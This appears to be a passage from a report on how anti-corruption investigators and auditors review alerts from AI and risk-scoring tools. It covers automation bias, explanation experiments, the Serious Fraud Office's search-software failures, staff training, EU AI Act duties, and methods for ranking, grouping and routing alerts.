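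How corruption investigators respond to an alert would depend heavily on what they already believe. An auditor who has suspected a mayor for years may accept a weak alert about him and dismiss a strong one about an official she respects. Both decisions would look like ordinary professional judgment in the case file. Nobody appears to have tested this with corruption investigators, but they often know the officials and firms in their region, so they have more prior opinions to defend than volunteers who read about a fictional teacher.

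### Explanations beside a score

A common response to these problems is to show reviewers why a case received a high score. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model approves or rejects most purchases automatically and sends the uncertain ones to people.

In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts saw the purchase data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with both the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the lists.

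The score made the analysts faster but apparently less accurate. With the data alone, they took an average of 60 seconds and got 62 per cent of decisions right, compared with 45 seconds and 51 per cent with the score. With explanations, accuracy was between 57 and 60 per cent. The experiment was small, with 200 purchases in each of the first two stages, and chance could explain the drop in accuracy (p = 0.08).

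It was also unrealistic, because half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15 per cent of those that normally reach the analysts. In signal detection terms, the analysts may have kept the strict criterion that suited their normal work. Even in the best of the three stages, they caught little more than a third of the fraud.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, using the real fraud rate and 500 purchases in each condition. Analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two extra conditions showed explanations with random or plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation made a difference.

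| What analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases wrongly declined | Decisions analysts felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 | 77% | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Data and score | 51 | 82% | 49% | 12% | 24% |
| Data, score and real explanation | 58–67 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 27–36% |
| Data, score and random or irrelevant features | 56–62 | 81–83% | 30–39% | 10% | similar to score alone |

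This time the score helped analysts work faster and decline fewer legitimate purchases, while they caught about the same share of fraud. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. With LIME and TreeInterpreter explanations, analysts were also significantly more confident in their decisions.

Accuracy is again a poor measure, since approving every purchase would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With their settings, approving a fraudulent purchase costs 3.75 times as much as declining an honest one of the same value. The loss was 9.5 per cent with the data alone and 8.9 per cent with the score, a difference that could be due to chance.

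Much of the time saving may also come from confidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. Analysts referred 5.9 per cent of purchases without the score and 2.2 per cent with it. If the average times include this penalty, as the paper's discussion suggests, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer referrals, and the analysts' own reading time fell by only about six seconds.

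Fewer referrals would not necessarily benefit an anti-corruption agency. A senior colleague's review takes time, but it may be the only stage at which someone notices an unusual scheme.

The main weakness of both experiments is that three people made all the decisions. They also saw the data-only stage first and the explanations later, so practice could account for part of the gain from the score, though it can't easily account for why the explanations slowed them down. With about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition, the apparent drop in fraud caught, from 49 per cent to about 40, could be chance or a real harm that the experiment was too small to confirm.

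The Dutch police experiment also found that explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations. Together, the studies cast doubt on the assumption that adding reasons to a score will improve decisions. Their findings apply less to the named red flags of a rule-based system, because an analyst can check those against the file, while a list of features shows only what influenced the model. The fraud analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that led them straight to the relevant data.

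A language model's summary differs from a score because the reviewer may read it instead of the documents, and none of these experiments tested that difference. If the summary of the road tender leaves out the shared director, nothing on the screen will show her that something is missing. This would be an omission error, and it could be harder to avoid than one caused by a missing alert. The fraud analysts' misplaced confidence suggests that fluent text could also make reviewers too confident, but this needs to be tested with working investigators. A summary that links each statement to a page in the file might save more time than a list of features did.

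### From seconds to weeks

The fraud analysts spent about a minute on each purchase, and the laboratory searchers spent seconds on each image. A corruption investigator may work on one case for weeks, during which she can request bank records, interview witnesses and change her mind several times.

The experiments therefore apply best to triage. An auditor working through a list of alerts makes many quick decisions about mostly clean cases, much as the searchers did. False alarms, time pressure and the rarity of corrupt cases could all make her close files too quickly. People in the laboratory did better when they could correct a hasty answer. An auditor has that chance during a long investigation, but not with an alert that she closes in five minutes and never reopens.

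Once an investigation is under way, wandering attention should matter less, but prior beliefs could matter more because the investigator chooses which evidence to collect. If she trusts an official, she may not ask for the records that would prove her wrong. Participants in the experiments on selective adherence did not have this choice because the researchers gave them all the information. However, investigators usually work with colleagues and must justify their conclusions to a prosecutor or a court, which should expose some of these errors.

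The best criterion also changes during a case. At triage, a miss may well be ten times as harmful as a false alarm, because the next step is only to request documents. Before a public accusation, the reverse may be true, and the same rule would then require a probability of corruption of about 91 per cent instead of 9. With the same d′ of 1.5, an auditor who applied the 91 per cent standard when triaging tool A's alerts would pass on only about 2 per cent of the corrupt cases.

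## What investigators need to know, and how they are trained

Before an agency trains its staff to handle alerts, it should find out which mistakes they make. Few agencies seem to have done this. Most public institutions have no structured way to work out which AI skills their staff need, according to the OECD's *Building an AI-ready public workforce* (2026). Several related surveys record what institutions and auditors think of AI and of their own shortages, but they don't measure how well people interpret alerts.

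### What the surveys measured

The OECD survey of 59 organisations mentioned earlier is the one closest to anti-corruption work. Ugale and Hall published it in 2024 as *Generative AI for anti‑corruption and integrity in government*. The respondents came from the OECD's integrity and anti-corruption networks and included anti-corruption agencies, internal audit bodies and supreme audit institutions (national audit offices). They described how they used generative AI, and they expected it to help most in document-heavy work such as investigations and audits. The obstacle that concerned them most was a lack of skills and experience.

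That answer could mean several things. An office may lack engineers who can install a language model but have investigators who read alerts well. Another may report no shortage because nobody has checked. The questions were also about generative AI, and an investigator who has never used a chatbot may be very good at judging a single-bidder tender. Organisations that belong to an OECD network and answer its questionnaires are probably more interested in technology than the average agency.

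Newer surveys have the same limits. For *From sceptics to enthusiasts*, Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues surveyed 557 auditors at national and regional audit institutions in Europe. The auditors saw strong benefits in AI, especially for automation, data analysis and text processing, but were only moderately willing to use it. The researchers sorted them into sceptics, moderates and enthusiasts. These groups reflect attitudes rather than skill, and an enthusiast could easily be worse than a sceptic at spotting a false alert.

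*The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (OECD, 2026) draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions and lists limited technical expertise among their main difficulties. *International audit* (National Audit Office of Lithuania, 2026) reports that twelve European audit institutions found a shortage of AI specialists across government. Both findings are more about the people who build and run systems than those who review alerts.

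A review of 38 studies on technology and corruption found that most of the work was on software and much less was on the people who use it, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI and the Fight against Corruption*.

### Testing staff on old alerts

An agency could measure analysts' competence by testing them on old alerts whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it gives two analysts the same 40 alerts, 20 of them well founded, without telling them the outcomes. The first analyst refers 16 of the well-founded alerts and 4 of the others, while the second refers 10 of the well-founded alerts and 1 of the others.

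The two analysts are almost equally good at telling the groups apart, with a d′ of about 1.7 and 1.6. The second misses half of the real problems because she wants stronger evidence before she acts. A course on recognising cover bids would not help her much. She needs to be told clearly how much suspicion justifies a referral, and perhaps assured that nobody will blame her if a referral finds no wrongdoing.

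A test like this has weaknesses. With only 20 well-founded alerts, the first analyst's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so the results are more reliable for an office as a whole than for individuals. Some of the old outcomes will be wrong, because a colleague may have closed a rigged tender as clean. If half of the test alerts are well founded when the usual share is one in six, the analysts' usual standard won't suit the test. This may have happened with the fraud analysts in the first retailer experiment. Mixing a few old alerts into the normal workload would be more realistic, but it would leave analysts less time for new ones.

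### Six tasks and one alert

An investigator doesn't need to know how to build a model. She needs to be able to do six things with an alert:

1. Estimate how often alerts like it have been right.
2. Find out which records produced it and whether they are correct.
3. Look for an innocent explanation, and check that it is true.
4. Ask what the tool could have missed.
5. Recognise when a question needs a specialist.
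6. Record what she decided and why.

A fictional alert concerns a district hospital that is buying patient monitors for €400,000. It shows a score of 0.82 and three red flags: a single bidder, a deadline of eight days where 30 is usual, and a winning company only five months old.

An untrained reader might take the score to mean that the tender is 82 per cent likely to be corrupt. She might then count three separate pieces of evidence, write "probable shell company" and send the case to the investigations department. If she knows and likes the hospital's director, she might instead decide that hospital tenders are always rushed and close the alert with the note "OK". Either decision would take ten minutes, and anyone reading the file later would be unable to tell whether it was a good one.

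A trained reader starts with the office's log of past alerts. Staff confirmed a problem in nine of the 50 alerts with the same three red flags, or 18 per cent. That is far below 82 per cent but well above 9 per cent, the threshold at which an alert is worth opening if missing a real problem is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The log also keeps her from treating overlapping red flags as separate evidence. The flags overlap because a short deadline often leads to a single bid. If 2 per cent of all tenders are corrupt and she assumed that each of the three red flags independently tripled the odds, she would estimate a 36 per cent chance of corruption, twice the figure in the log.

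Next she checks the records and finds that the deadline and registration date are correct. But the company register shows that the firm took over the staff and contracts of a supplier founded in 2009, so she discounts the red flag for being a new company. In the log, alerts with only the other two red flags led to a confirmed problem in 12 per cent of cases, so she lowers her estimate, but not enough to close the file.

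The hospital says it set the deadline because its old monitors had failed a safety inspection. She asks for the inspection report and finds that it is four months older than the tender. The hospital was in a hurry because it had waited, which may be bad planning but neither clears the tender nor proves corruption.

The tool processed the database fields but not the technical specification, so she reads that herself. It requires an unusual connector, which may fit only one make of monitor. If specifications like this are four times as common in problem tenders as in clean ones, the probability rises from 12 to about 35 per cent. But she doesn't know whether other manufacturers offer the connector, so she asks a biomedical engineer, because a data scientist could not answer that question. The engineer says only one make has it and he can see no medical reason for it.

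She refers the case with a request for the hospital's correspondence about the specification. In her note, she makes no accusation but explains which red flag she discounted and why, which explanation she checked, and what the engineer told her. If the correspondence is harmless, the alert is logged as unfounded, which makes the estimate for the next such tender slightly better.

All these checks might take half a day or more, so an office with hundreds of alerts can't do them all for each one. But checking the log takes a minute, and checking the company register takes perhaps ten. An investigator who knows which checks are quick can do those first and stop early if they resolve the alert.

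### What the Serious Fraud Office's searches missed

Testing what a tool could have missed is the easiest of the six tasks to neglect, because nothing on the screen prompts investigators to do it. The United Kingdom's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has had to re-examine dozens of old convictions because its document-search software could have missed relevant material. That software doesn't raise alerts, but investigators can wrongly take an empty search result, like the absence of an alert, to mean that there is nothing to find.

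British prosecutors must follow up evidence that points away from a suspect and disclose to the defence any material that could help it. In a case with millions of documents they can't read everything, so they search for keywords. A freedom-of-information response from the Serious Fraud Office (2025) describes how its former system, Autonomy Introspect, handled these searches. The system treated six characters, including the full stop, the colon and the pound sign, as part of the word beside them. A search for "bribe" found documents where the word stood alone, but missed those where it appeared only with a full stop directly after it or only as "bribes".

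Users could avoid this by adding an asterisk. A search for "bribe*" found the word followed by a full stop, as well as "bribes", "bribed" and "bribery". A question mark stood for exactly one character, so "bribe?" found "bribes" but not "bribery".

A search found a document if the word appeared in it at least once without one of these characters attached. Searches were therefore less likely to miss long reports than short emails, in which someone may mention a payment only once, at the end of a sentence.

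The SFO's guidance and training covered all this and explained the asterisk and question mark, but the teams on two unrelated cases did not know about it. A defence lawyer wrote in the Law Gazette that some of the office's e-discovery staff seemed to have known, but either did not tell the case teams or did not grasp the consequences. The office also invited the defence to propose search terms without mentioning the problem, so the defence's searches could fail in the same way.

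The SFO identified 66 past convictions to check. By February 2026 only three cases remained, and the office had found nothing that cast doubt on a conviction, according to *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (Luxton, 2026).

This is reassuring about the convictions, but the searches may still have missed material. A review normally ended at the first stage if the case file showed that the team had followed the written guidance or used suitable search terms. At the time of the freedom-of-information request in 2025, the SFO had re-run searches in only four cases. The review was also looking for material that could help a convicted defendant, so it would not cover evidence against a suspect whom the office never charged because it hadn't found the right email.

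In November 2025 the SFO discovered another fault in Autonomy. It had not properly opened some container files, such as zipped folders, so some of their contents may never have been available to search. Luxton put the number of cases at about 20. According to the Law Gazette (2026), more than 40 unopened containers in the London Mining prosecution held 600,000 items. Investigators could not have found these items with any search terms. The prosecution ended in February 2026.

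The replacement system, Axcelerate, also had a fault, which altered how some words appeared in documents. Wagstaff reported in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* (February 2025) that staff noticed the fault and the office spent some months fixing it. Even a thorough knowledge of Autonomy's punctuation would not have better prepared users for this fault.

Investigators therefore need ways of testing for omissions that work even when they don't know what the fault is. There are three simple ones:

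- Search for documents already known to be in the collection. If a search finds only 14 of 20 known emails about a payment, something is wrong with the terms or the software.
- Compare the number of files that went in with the number that the system can search. This would expose unopened containers.
- Read a random sample of the documents that the search did not return.

Staff should understand the limit of the last test. If 300 documents chosen at random from the unreturned ones contain nothing relevant, the investigator can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the unreturned documents are relevant. In a collection of a million, nearly 10,000 relevant documents could still have been missed.

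The same tests would work on tools that raise alerts. Each month, an audit office could enter a dummy tender with an obvious red flag and see whether an alert appears. It could also compare the number of tenders on the procurement portal with the number its tool has screened.

The SFO now pays between £60,000 and £90,000 a month for training and support on Axcelerate, roughly two to three times what it pays to renew the licence. The SFO does not say how much of this goes on training. A government-commissioned review of disclosure by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, published in March 2025, concluded that the disclosure system was sound but that the government urgently needed to invest in training and resources, according to a summary by Swift, Kelly and Bhadelia. Spending more on training material alone may not help, since the two case teams' office already had the right material.

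### Courses for auditors and other officials

Portugal's audit court, the Tribunal de Contas, is an example of what a course would have to cover. *Using digital technology to strengthen oversight of public procurement in Portugal* (Hlacs and Wells, 2025) describes a risk model for public contracts that the court developed with help from the OECD and NOVA University Lisbon. The model produces three kinds of red flag, and an auditor has to check each kind differently.

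One kind of alert marks a simple breach, such as no competition for a high-value contract, which an auditor can confirm in the file. Another marks a repeated pattern, such as a company that always wins, and to judge it she needs to know how many firms in the region could do the work. A third comes from a machine-learning model that flags unusual activity. When she reviews these alerts, she has to remember that unusual contracts are often honest and that a scheme used by everyone will look normal. Hlacs and Wells recommend continuous learning, staff feedback and regular involvement of the bodies that supply the data. An auditor who talks to those bodies can learn, for example, that a blank field means "not applicable" in one database and "unknown" in another.

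The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, included hiring specialists and developing staff skills in its first AI strategy in 2024. It says it has completed the activities in that strategy, and it has adopted another for 2026 to 2030. Only testing staff before and after training would show whether it improved their judgment.

Auditors of EU funds can also take "AI and Data Mining Tools in the Audit of EU Funds Work", a two-part course that the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA) announced in *How Can AI Strengthen the Audit and Management of EU Funds?*. EIPA scheduled the first part for three days in Lisbon in September 2026 and the second for three days in December. The speakers include staff of the EU's anti-fraud office and its public prosecutor, who handle cases that auditors refer and should know which referrals are useful.

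Most other public-sector courses are more general. The table compares the EIPA course with some of the examples in the OECD's 2026 brief.

| Course | Participants | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| French health insurance fund | Its own staff | 1 hour, online and self-paced | Basics and risks of generative AI |
| GovTech Germany | Digital and data specialists | 4 hours, in person | Uses of generative AI in public services |
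| EIPA, AI Act | Digital specialists | 2 days | Complying with the AI Act |
| EIPA, EU funds | People who manage, control or audit EU funds | Two parts of 3 days | AI and data mining in audits |
| Austrian Federal Administrative Academy | People working towards its certificate | 8 days within three years | AI, digital or data topics |

An hour is long enough to explain that most alerts may be unfounded, but too short to practise on real files. The OECD says that courses with a trainer, online or in person, work better than self-paced ones, and that training should include practical work related to the participants' jobs. That advice draws on a review of management training in government, so this evidence also comes from another field. The OECD's brief also recommends measuring the effects of training, but gives no results for any of the courses it describes.

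The OECD advises integrity bodies to start using generative AI on low-risk work so that they can build capacity before moving on to analysis. An investigator could, for example, use a language model to summarise a closed case she already knows, then check every sentence against the file.

### Can people learn to read the odds?

Psychologists have tested ways to teach two of the most important skills, estimating how often an alert is right and noticing when a tool is wrong. Their participants were mostly students and other volunteers, so all these findings come from outside anti-corruption work.

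The most successful way to teach the first skill is to replace percentages with counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. People who hear that the invented tool A flags 80 per cent of corrupt tenders and 10 per cent of clean ones may conclude that a flagged tender is probably corrupt. If they hear instead that it flags 160 corrupt tenders and 980 clean ones, they can see that a flagged tender is probably clean.

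People solve problems of this type much more often when the figures are given as counts rather than percentages, though most still get the answer wrong. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with percentages and 46 per cent with counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 35 articles in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found a similar advantage but much lower accuracy, with about 4 per cent correct for percentages and 24 per cent for counts.

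Teaching people to reason about probabilities also helps. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) compared a computer tutorial that taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule with one that taught them to turn the problem into counts. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the group that learned to use counts improved more at first and retained more later.

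An anti-corruption agency could teach a lesson like this in a morning, but it shouldn't expect every investigator to do the calculation for every alert. The agency can work out the figure once for each type of alert and teach staff to look it up. It is harder to recognize when the figure doesn't apply, for instance because it comes from road contracts and the alert concerns medical equipment. None of these experiments tested that skill.

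Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to teach people to notice a tool's errors by letting them experience some. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had occasionally seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although still not completely. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

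In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tried explanation instead, using a flight simulation. Participants trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they were no better at noticing problems when the aid gave no warning. People may find it easier to doubt a recommendation in front of them than to think of a problem the aid has missed. The result fits what happened at the SFO, where written guidance about the software's limits was not enough.

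In another experiment from 2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. An agency could copy this by having a supervisor meet each analyst every month to discuss a few alerts chosen at random from all the closed ones. If the supervisor discusses only dismissals that went wrong, analysts will learn to refer everything.

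The experiments suggest that a course should spend less time on lectures about bias and more on files in which the tool has made a mistake. Participants might get ten alerts and five tenders that raised no alert. One alert would have a price attached to the wrong bidder, and one tender would split a contract to stay below the tool's minimum value. Participants would have to find both errors. Nobody appears to have tested such a course on corruption investigators, but an agency with 40 staff could train half of them first and compare how the two halves perform on the same set of old alerts.

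### Training everyone or hiring analysts

Some agencies may prefer to leave the software to data analysts. Analysts can check a suspicious score in ways that few investigators will ever learn, and an investigator who takes one course may forget most of it before needing it.

There is little reason to expect that just adding a second person will help. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared pairs with people working alone, and the pairs were just as likely to miss events the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice. But both members of each pair had the same job and information. An investigator and an analyst know different things, so they may correct each other in ways that two pilots in a simulator could not.

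The number of analysts an agency needs depends on how many alerts require both an investigator and an analyst. An agency with 40 investigators might receive 600 alerts a year, of which 60 raise a real question about the data or the model. If each of these takes an analyst three days, the work takes 180 days, which one analyst can do in a year of 220 working days. But untrained investigators won't know which 60 to send. If they send 200 to be safe, the agency needs almost three analysts, or alerts will pile up again. If they send too few, data errors will lead to accusations even though the analyst had time to catch them.

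Three days of training for all 40 investigators would take 120 working days, a little over half of one analyst's year. If it reduced unnecessary requests from 140 to 70, it would save 210 days of analysts' time in the first year. These figures are invented, and training may not have that much effect. The example still shows why basic training and specialist help are hard to separate. Everyone who closes alerts needs to be able to do the six tasks at a basic level, partly so that they know when to ask for help.

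Public administrations struggle to recruit IT professionals, according to the OECD, and an agency that depends on one analyst loses most of its expertise when that person leaves. As the SFO's two case teams show, an analyst elsewhere in the building is also of little help if investigators don't realize they have a question to ask.

Portugal's audit court combined knowledge of auditing and data analysis from the start by putting an audit director in charge of its part of the risk-model project, with a data analyst to support her. A smaller agency might have an analyst spend one day a week with the investigators who open the alerts. The analyst would see which alerts they misread, and they could tell her which rules waste their time.

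### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, training is partly a legal matter. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that infer their outputs from data, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore covers trained risk models and language models, but probably not a plain list of red flags.

The strictest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. For law enforcement authorities, these include judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that a person will offend, and profiling people to detect or investigate crimes. A model that ranks officials by corruption risk for an anti-corruption police force would probably be high-risk, while one that ranks tenders for an audit court without criminal powers probably would not. Many cases between these two are unclear, such as a police tool that ranks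 small companies hardly distinguishable from their owners. Under the recitals, systems for the administrative work of financial intelligence units, and of tax and customs authorities, should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

The EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it allows tools that support a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime. An EU agency would need legal advice before scoring civil servants as Brazil's MARA did.

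Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, is not limited to high-risk systems. In January 2026 the OECD described it as requiring organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff have a "sufficient level of AI literacy". By then the European Commission had proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU amended the Act later in 2026, so agencies should work from the amended text rather than older guides to Article 4.

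Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

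These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 do not set a number of training hours or a pass mark. Testing reviewers on old alerts would give an agency some evidence that they are competent, and much better evidence than a list of who attended a one-hour course.

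## Reducing the number of alerts without losing the serious ones

Training makes each review more reliable, but trained staff still have limited time. An office can shorten their list by raising the alert threshold, but then it never looks at the cases just below it, however serious they are. It can also keep the threshold low and change the order in which people see alerts, combine related alerts, or send them to whoever can judge them best. Most tests of these methods come from cybersecurity and card fraud, and nobody appears to have compared the methods in an anti-corruption agency.

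### Working down a ranked list

An office that ranks cases needs a score for each one and an estimate of how many reviews its staff can finish. The software sorts the cases by score, and staff work down from the top until their time runs out. The cut-off therefore depends on staff capacity, and staff get further down the list in a quiet week than when two people are on leave.

In the earlier example, an office that picked 300 of tool A's flags at random found about 42 corrupt tenders. If tool B is the same model with a higher threshold, the office would find about 114 by starting at the top of tool A's list.

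Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested alert ranking in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, using eight sets of cybersecurity alerts from one company network and four test environments. An alert scored higher if the same machine or user had recently set off many alerts or several different rules, or if the rule that triggered it rarely fired. The score also depended on the severity level the rule's author had set and on whether the alerts came at regular intervals, as those from routine automated tasks do.

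The combined score averaged an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. It needs no training data, which would suit an agency with few confirmed cases.

As the Colombian models showed, a model can have a high AUC but low precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operation, where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to real attacks. With one true alert among 10,000, analysts using a ranking with an AUC of 0.92 could expect to read about 800 false alerts before the real one. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by the quality of the alerts that analysts have time to reach in a day.

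Investigators may never open the cases at the bottom of a ranked list. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. For the alerts that Alice raised in 2021 on bodies overseen by Brazil's comptroller general, this rate could have been as high as 86 per cent. If an office reports the rate alongside its completed reviews, managers can at least see how much it is leaving out.

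### Money at stake and time left

A ranking by probability puts the likeliest cases first, however little money they involve. An office can instead estimate how much loss a review could prevent:

expected preventable loss = probability of corruption × money at stake × share still preventable

The money at stake is what the government would lose if the suspicion were true, such as an overcharge, and not the whole value of the contract. Five invented cases show how much the order can change:

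| Case | Probability | Money at stake | Expected loss | Share still preventable | Expected preventable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School furniture | 60% | €20,000 | €12,000 | 100% | €12,000 |
| Office cleaning | 50% | €40,000 | €20,000 | 100% | €20,000 |
| Road resurfacing | 40% | €300,000 | €120,000 | 100% | €120,000 |
| Bridge repair, contract signed | 30% | €1,500,000 | €450,000 | 10% | €45,000 |
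| Hospital scanners | 15% | €2,000,000 | €300,000 | 100% | €300,000 |

Suppose staff have time for two reviews. If they rank alerts by probability, they choose the furniture and the cleaning, and prevent an average loss of €32,000. If they rank by expected loss, they choose the bridge and the scanners and prevent €345,000, even though the bridge contract is already signed. If they also allow for the time left, they choose the scanners and the road and prevent €420,000.

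The list that best prevents losses has lower precision. Reviews of the furniture and the cleaning would find corruption 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for the scanners and the road. A manager who judges the office by precision would therefore push staff towards small cases.

The example assumes that every review takes equally long. Uetz and colleagues make the same assumption because they know of no accepted way to predict review time. If the scanners took four days to review and the road took one, the road would come first, because reviewing it would prevent €120,000 in losses per day of work, compared with €75,000 for the scanners.

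Less of a loss can usually be prevented once the buyer has signed the contract. Ukraine's DOZORRO monitoring programme most often starts its checks before signing so that buyers can still adjust their prices, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *UAH 87 Million Saved*.

Prices can also come down after a contract is signed. In October 2025 a regional department in Kharkiv signed a UAH 3 billion contract for a cancer centre. DOZORRO's analysts questioned the prices of materials the following January, and the department reduced the contract's value in June, according to Transparency International Ukraine (2026). An office should therefore estimate the preventable share from its own past cases rather than set it to zero once a contract is signed.

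Weighting by money can also cause problems. Small municipalities may never get a review, and officials who know this can keep their contracts small. A bribe to approve a faulty medical device may involve little money but do great harm. Errors in the probability also matter more for large contracts. If the true probability for the scanners were 1.5 per cent, their expected preventable loss would be €30,000 and they would drop from first place to third. Reserving some reviews for small contracts would address the neglect of small municipalities, but an office can find errors in its probabilities only by comparing its scores with what reviews found.

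### One file for related alerts

When there are three alerts about the same tender, three people often end up reading the same documents. The software can prevent this by grouping alerts that share an identifier within a set period and giving one investigator a single file with all the alerts in the group. This requires reliable identifiers for tenders, firms and officials.

Suppose an office receives 60 alerts a week on 20 tenders, three for each. Getting and reading the documents for a tender takes 50 minutes, and checking each alert takes another ten. Reviewing the three alerts on each tender together would reduce the weekly work from 60 hours to less than 27, without suppressing any alerts.

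Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, also groups alerts by what they may mean. *Integrando a análise de dados ao dia a dia do auditor*, by Santos, Santos and colleagues, describes a platform called Parts, on which a particular set of alerts can indicate a "typology", or known pattern of irregular conduct. Auditors then don't have to work out the pattern from separate alerts.

Wrongly matching two names can merge an honest firm's tenders with a suspicious firm's, and missing a match can leave related alerts separate. A large file can also hide one serious alert among nine trivial ones, and closing the file may close all ten. An investigator should therefore record a verdict on each alert, and a new alert should reopen the file.

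The office also has to decide how to score a merged file, since a simple count of alerts would overrate cases like the emergency purchase after a flood. In cybersecurity, Uetz and colleagues scored the number of different rules triggered separately from the total number of alerts, because a harmless fault can set off the same rule hundreds of times. Scoring the number of different rules would still overrate the flood purchase, because several rules misfire there for the same reason.

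### Matching the alert to the reviewer

Routing assigns each alert to a reviewer based on the alert's subject and the reviewer's knowledge and workload. An alert about a medical tender might go to someone who knows the hospital equipment market, and one about a chain of shell companies might go to a financial investigator.

The benefit of routing alerts to specialists depends on how well the mix of alerts matches the reviewers' expertise. Suppose a medical specialist and a road specialist can each handle 40 alerts, and each is right 80 per cent of the time in her own field and 60 per cent outside it. If they split each type of alert evenly, they make 56 correct decisions. Routing raises that to 64 if 40 alerts are medical and 40 concern roads. If 60 are medical and 20 concern roads, the road specialist has to take 20 medical alerts, and the number rises only to 60. Sending all 60 medical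 alerts to the medical specialist would leave her with a backlog of 20.

Alerts also have to reach people where they work. At the TCU, only auditors who could program were able to use much of the data at first. Parts now delivers alerts through tools auditors already use, so an alert about a contract can appear in Microsoft Word while an auditor is writing a report on it. This saves the auditor a search, but someone still has to receive the alerts about contracts that nobody is auditing.

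Local knowledge makes it harder to decide who should review an alert. The auditor who knows a town's officials best may understand an alert about them at once, but she may also be friends with one of them or have long suspected one. An office could send such alerts to someone from another region and let the local auditor supply the background.

### Signals that skip the queue

Some signals, such as a payment to a company owned by the official who approved it, are too serious to leave to a ranking. A model that has seen very few such cases may score them poorly. An office can write a short list of these signals and send every match straight to a named person, who must decide within a day and can't close the alert unless a colleague agrees.

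The urgent path fails if its list of signals grows. In the earlier example of an office with 90 review hours a week, five urgent cases of three hours each would take 15 hours. Twenty would take 60, leaving only 30 for the ordinary queue. Germany's financial intelligence unit, which has a separate path for urgent reports, gave a rise in urgent cases as one reason for its backlog. A cap on the hours for urgent cases would force managers to remove a signal when they add one, or to ask for more staff.

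### Using closed alerts to repair the rules

A verdict of "unfounded" is more useful to developers if it includes a reason. In *CORTEX*, a system for cybersecurity alerts, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) sort the alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, wrong data and too little evidence to decide. Developers can fix a flawed rule or a data error, but they should not treat an alert with too little evidence as proof that the case was clean.

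Suppose a rule about short deadlines raised 200 alerts last year, of which four were well founded. The notes show that 120 of the unfounded ones concerned genuine emergencies. If the office exempts emergency purchases, it keeps the four well-founded alerts and has 80 to review, so precision rises from 2 to 5 per cent. But an official who learns of the exemption can falsely claim an emergency, so someone should still check a few exempt purchases.

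DOZORRO launched a test version of its software in November 2018 with a model that was meant to learn from reviewers' feedback, keeping suspicions they had confirmed and discarding those they had rejected, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO Artificial Intelligence to Find Violations in ProZorro* (2018). The software's developer, Volodymyr Flionts, argued that corrupt officials adapt to published criteria, and that a model would adapt too if it kept learning.

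According to Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?*, the civil society groups that use DOZORRO choose violations from a standard catalogue and also report when they find none. Without those negative reports, developers could not tell an unfounded suspicion from an unchecked one.

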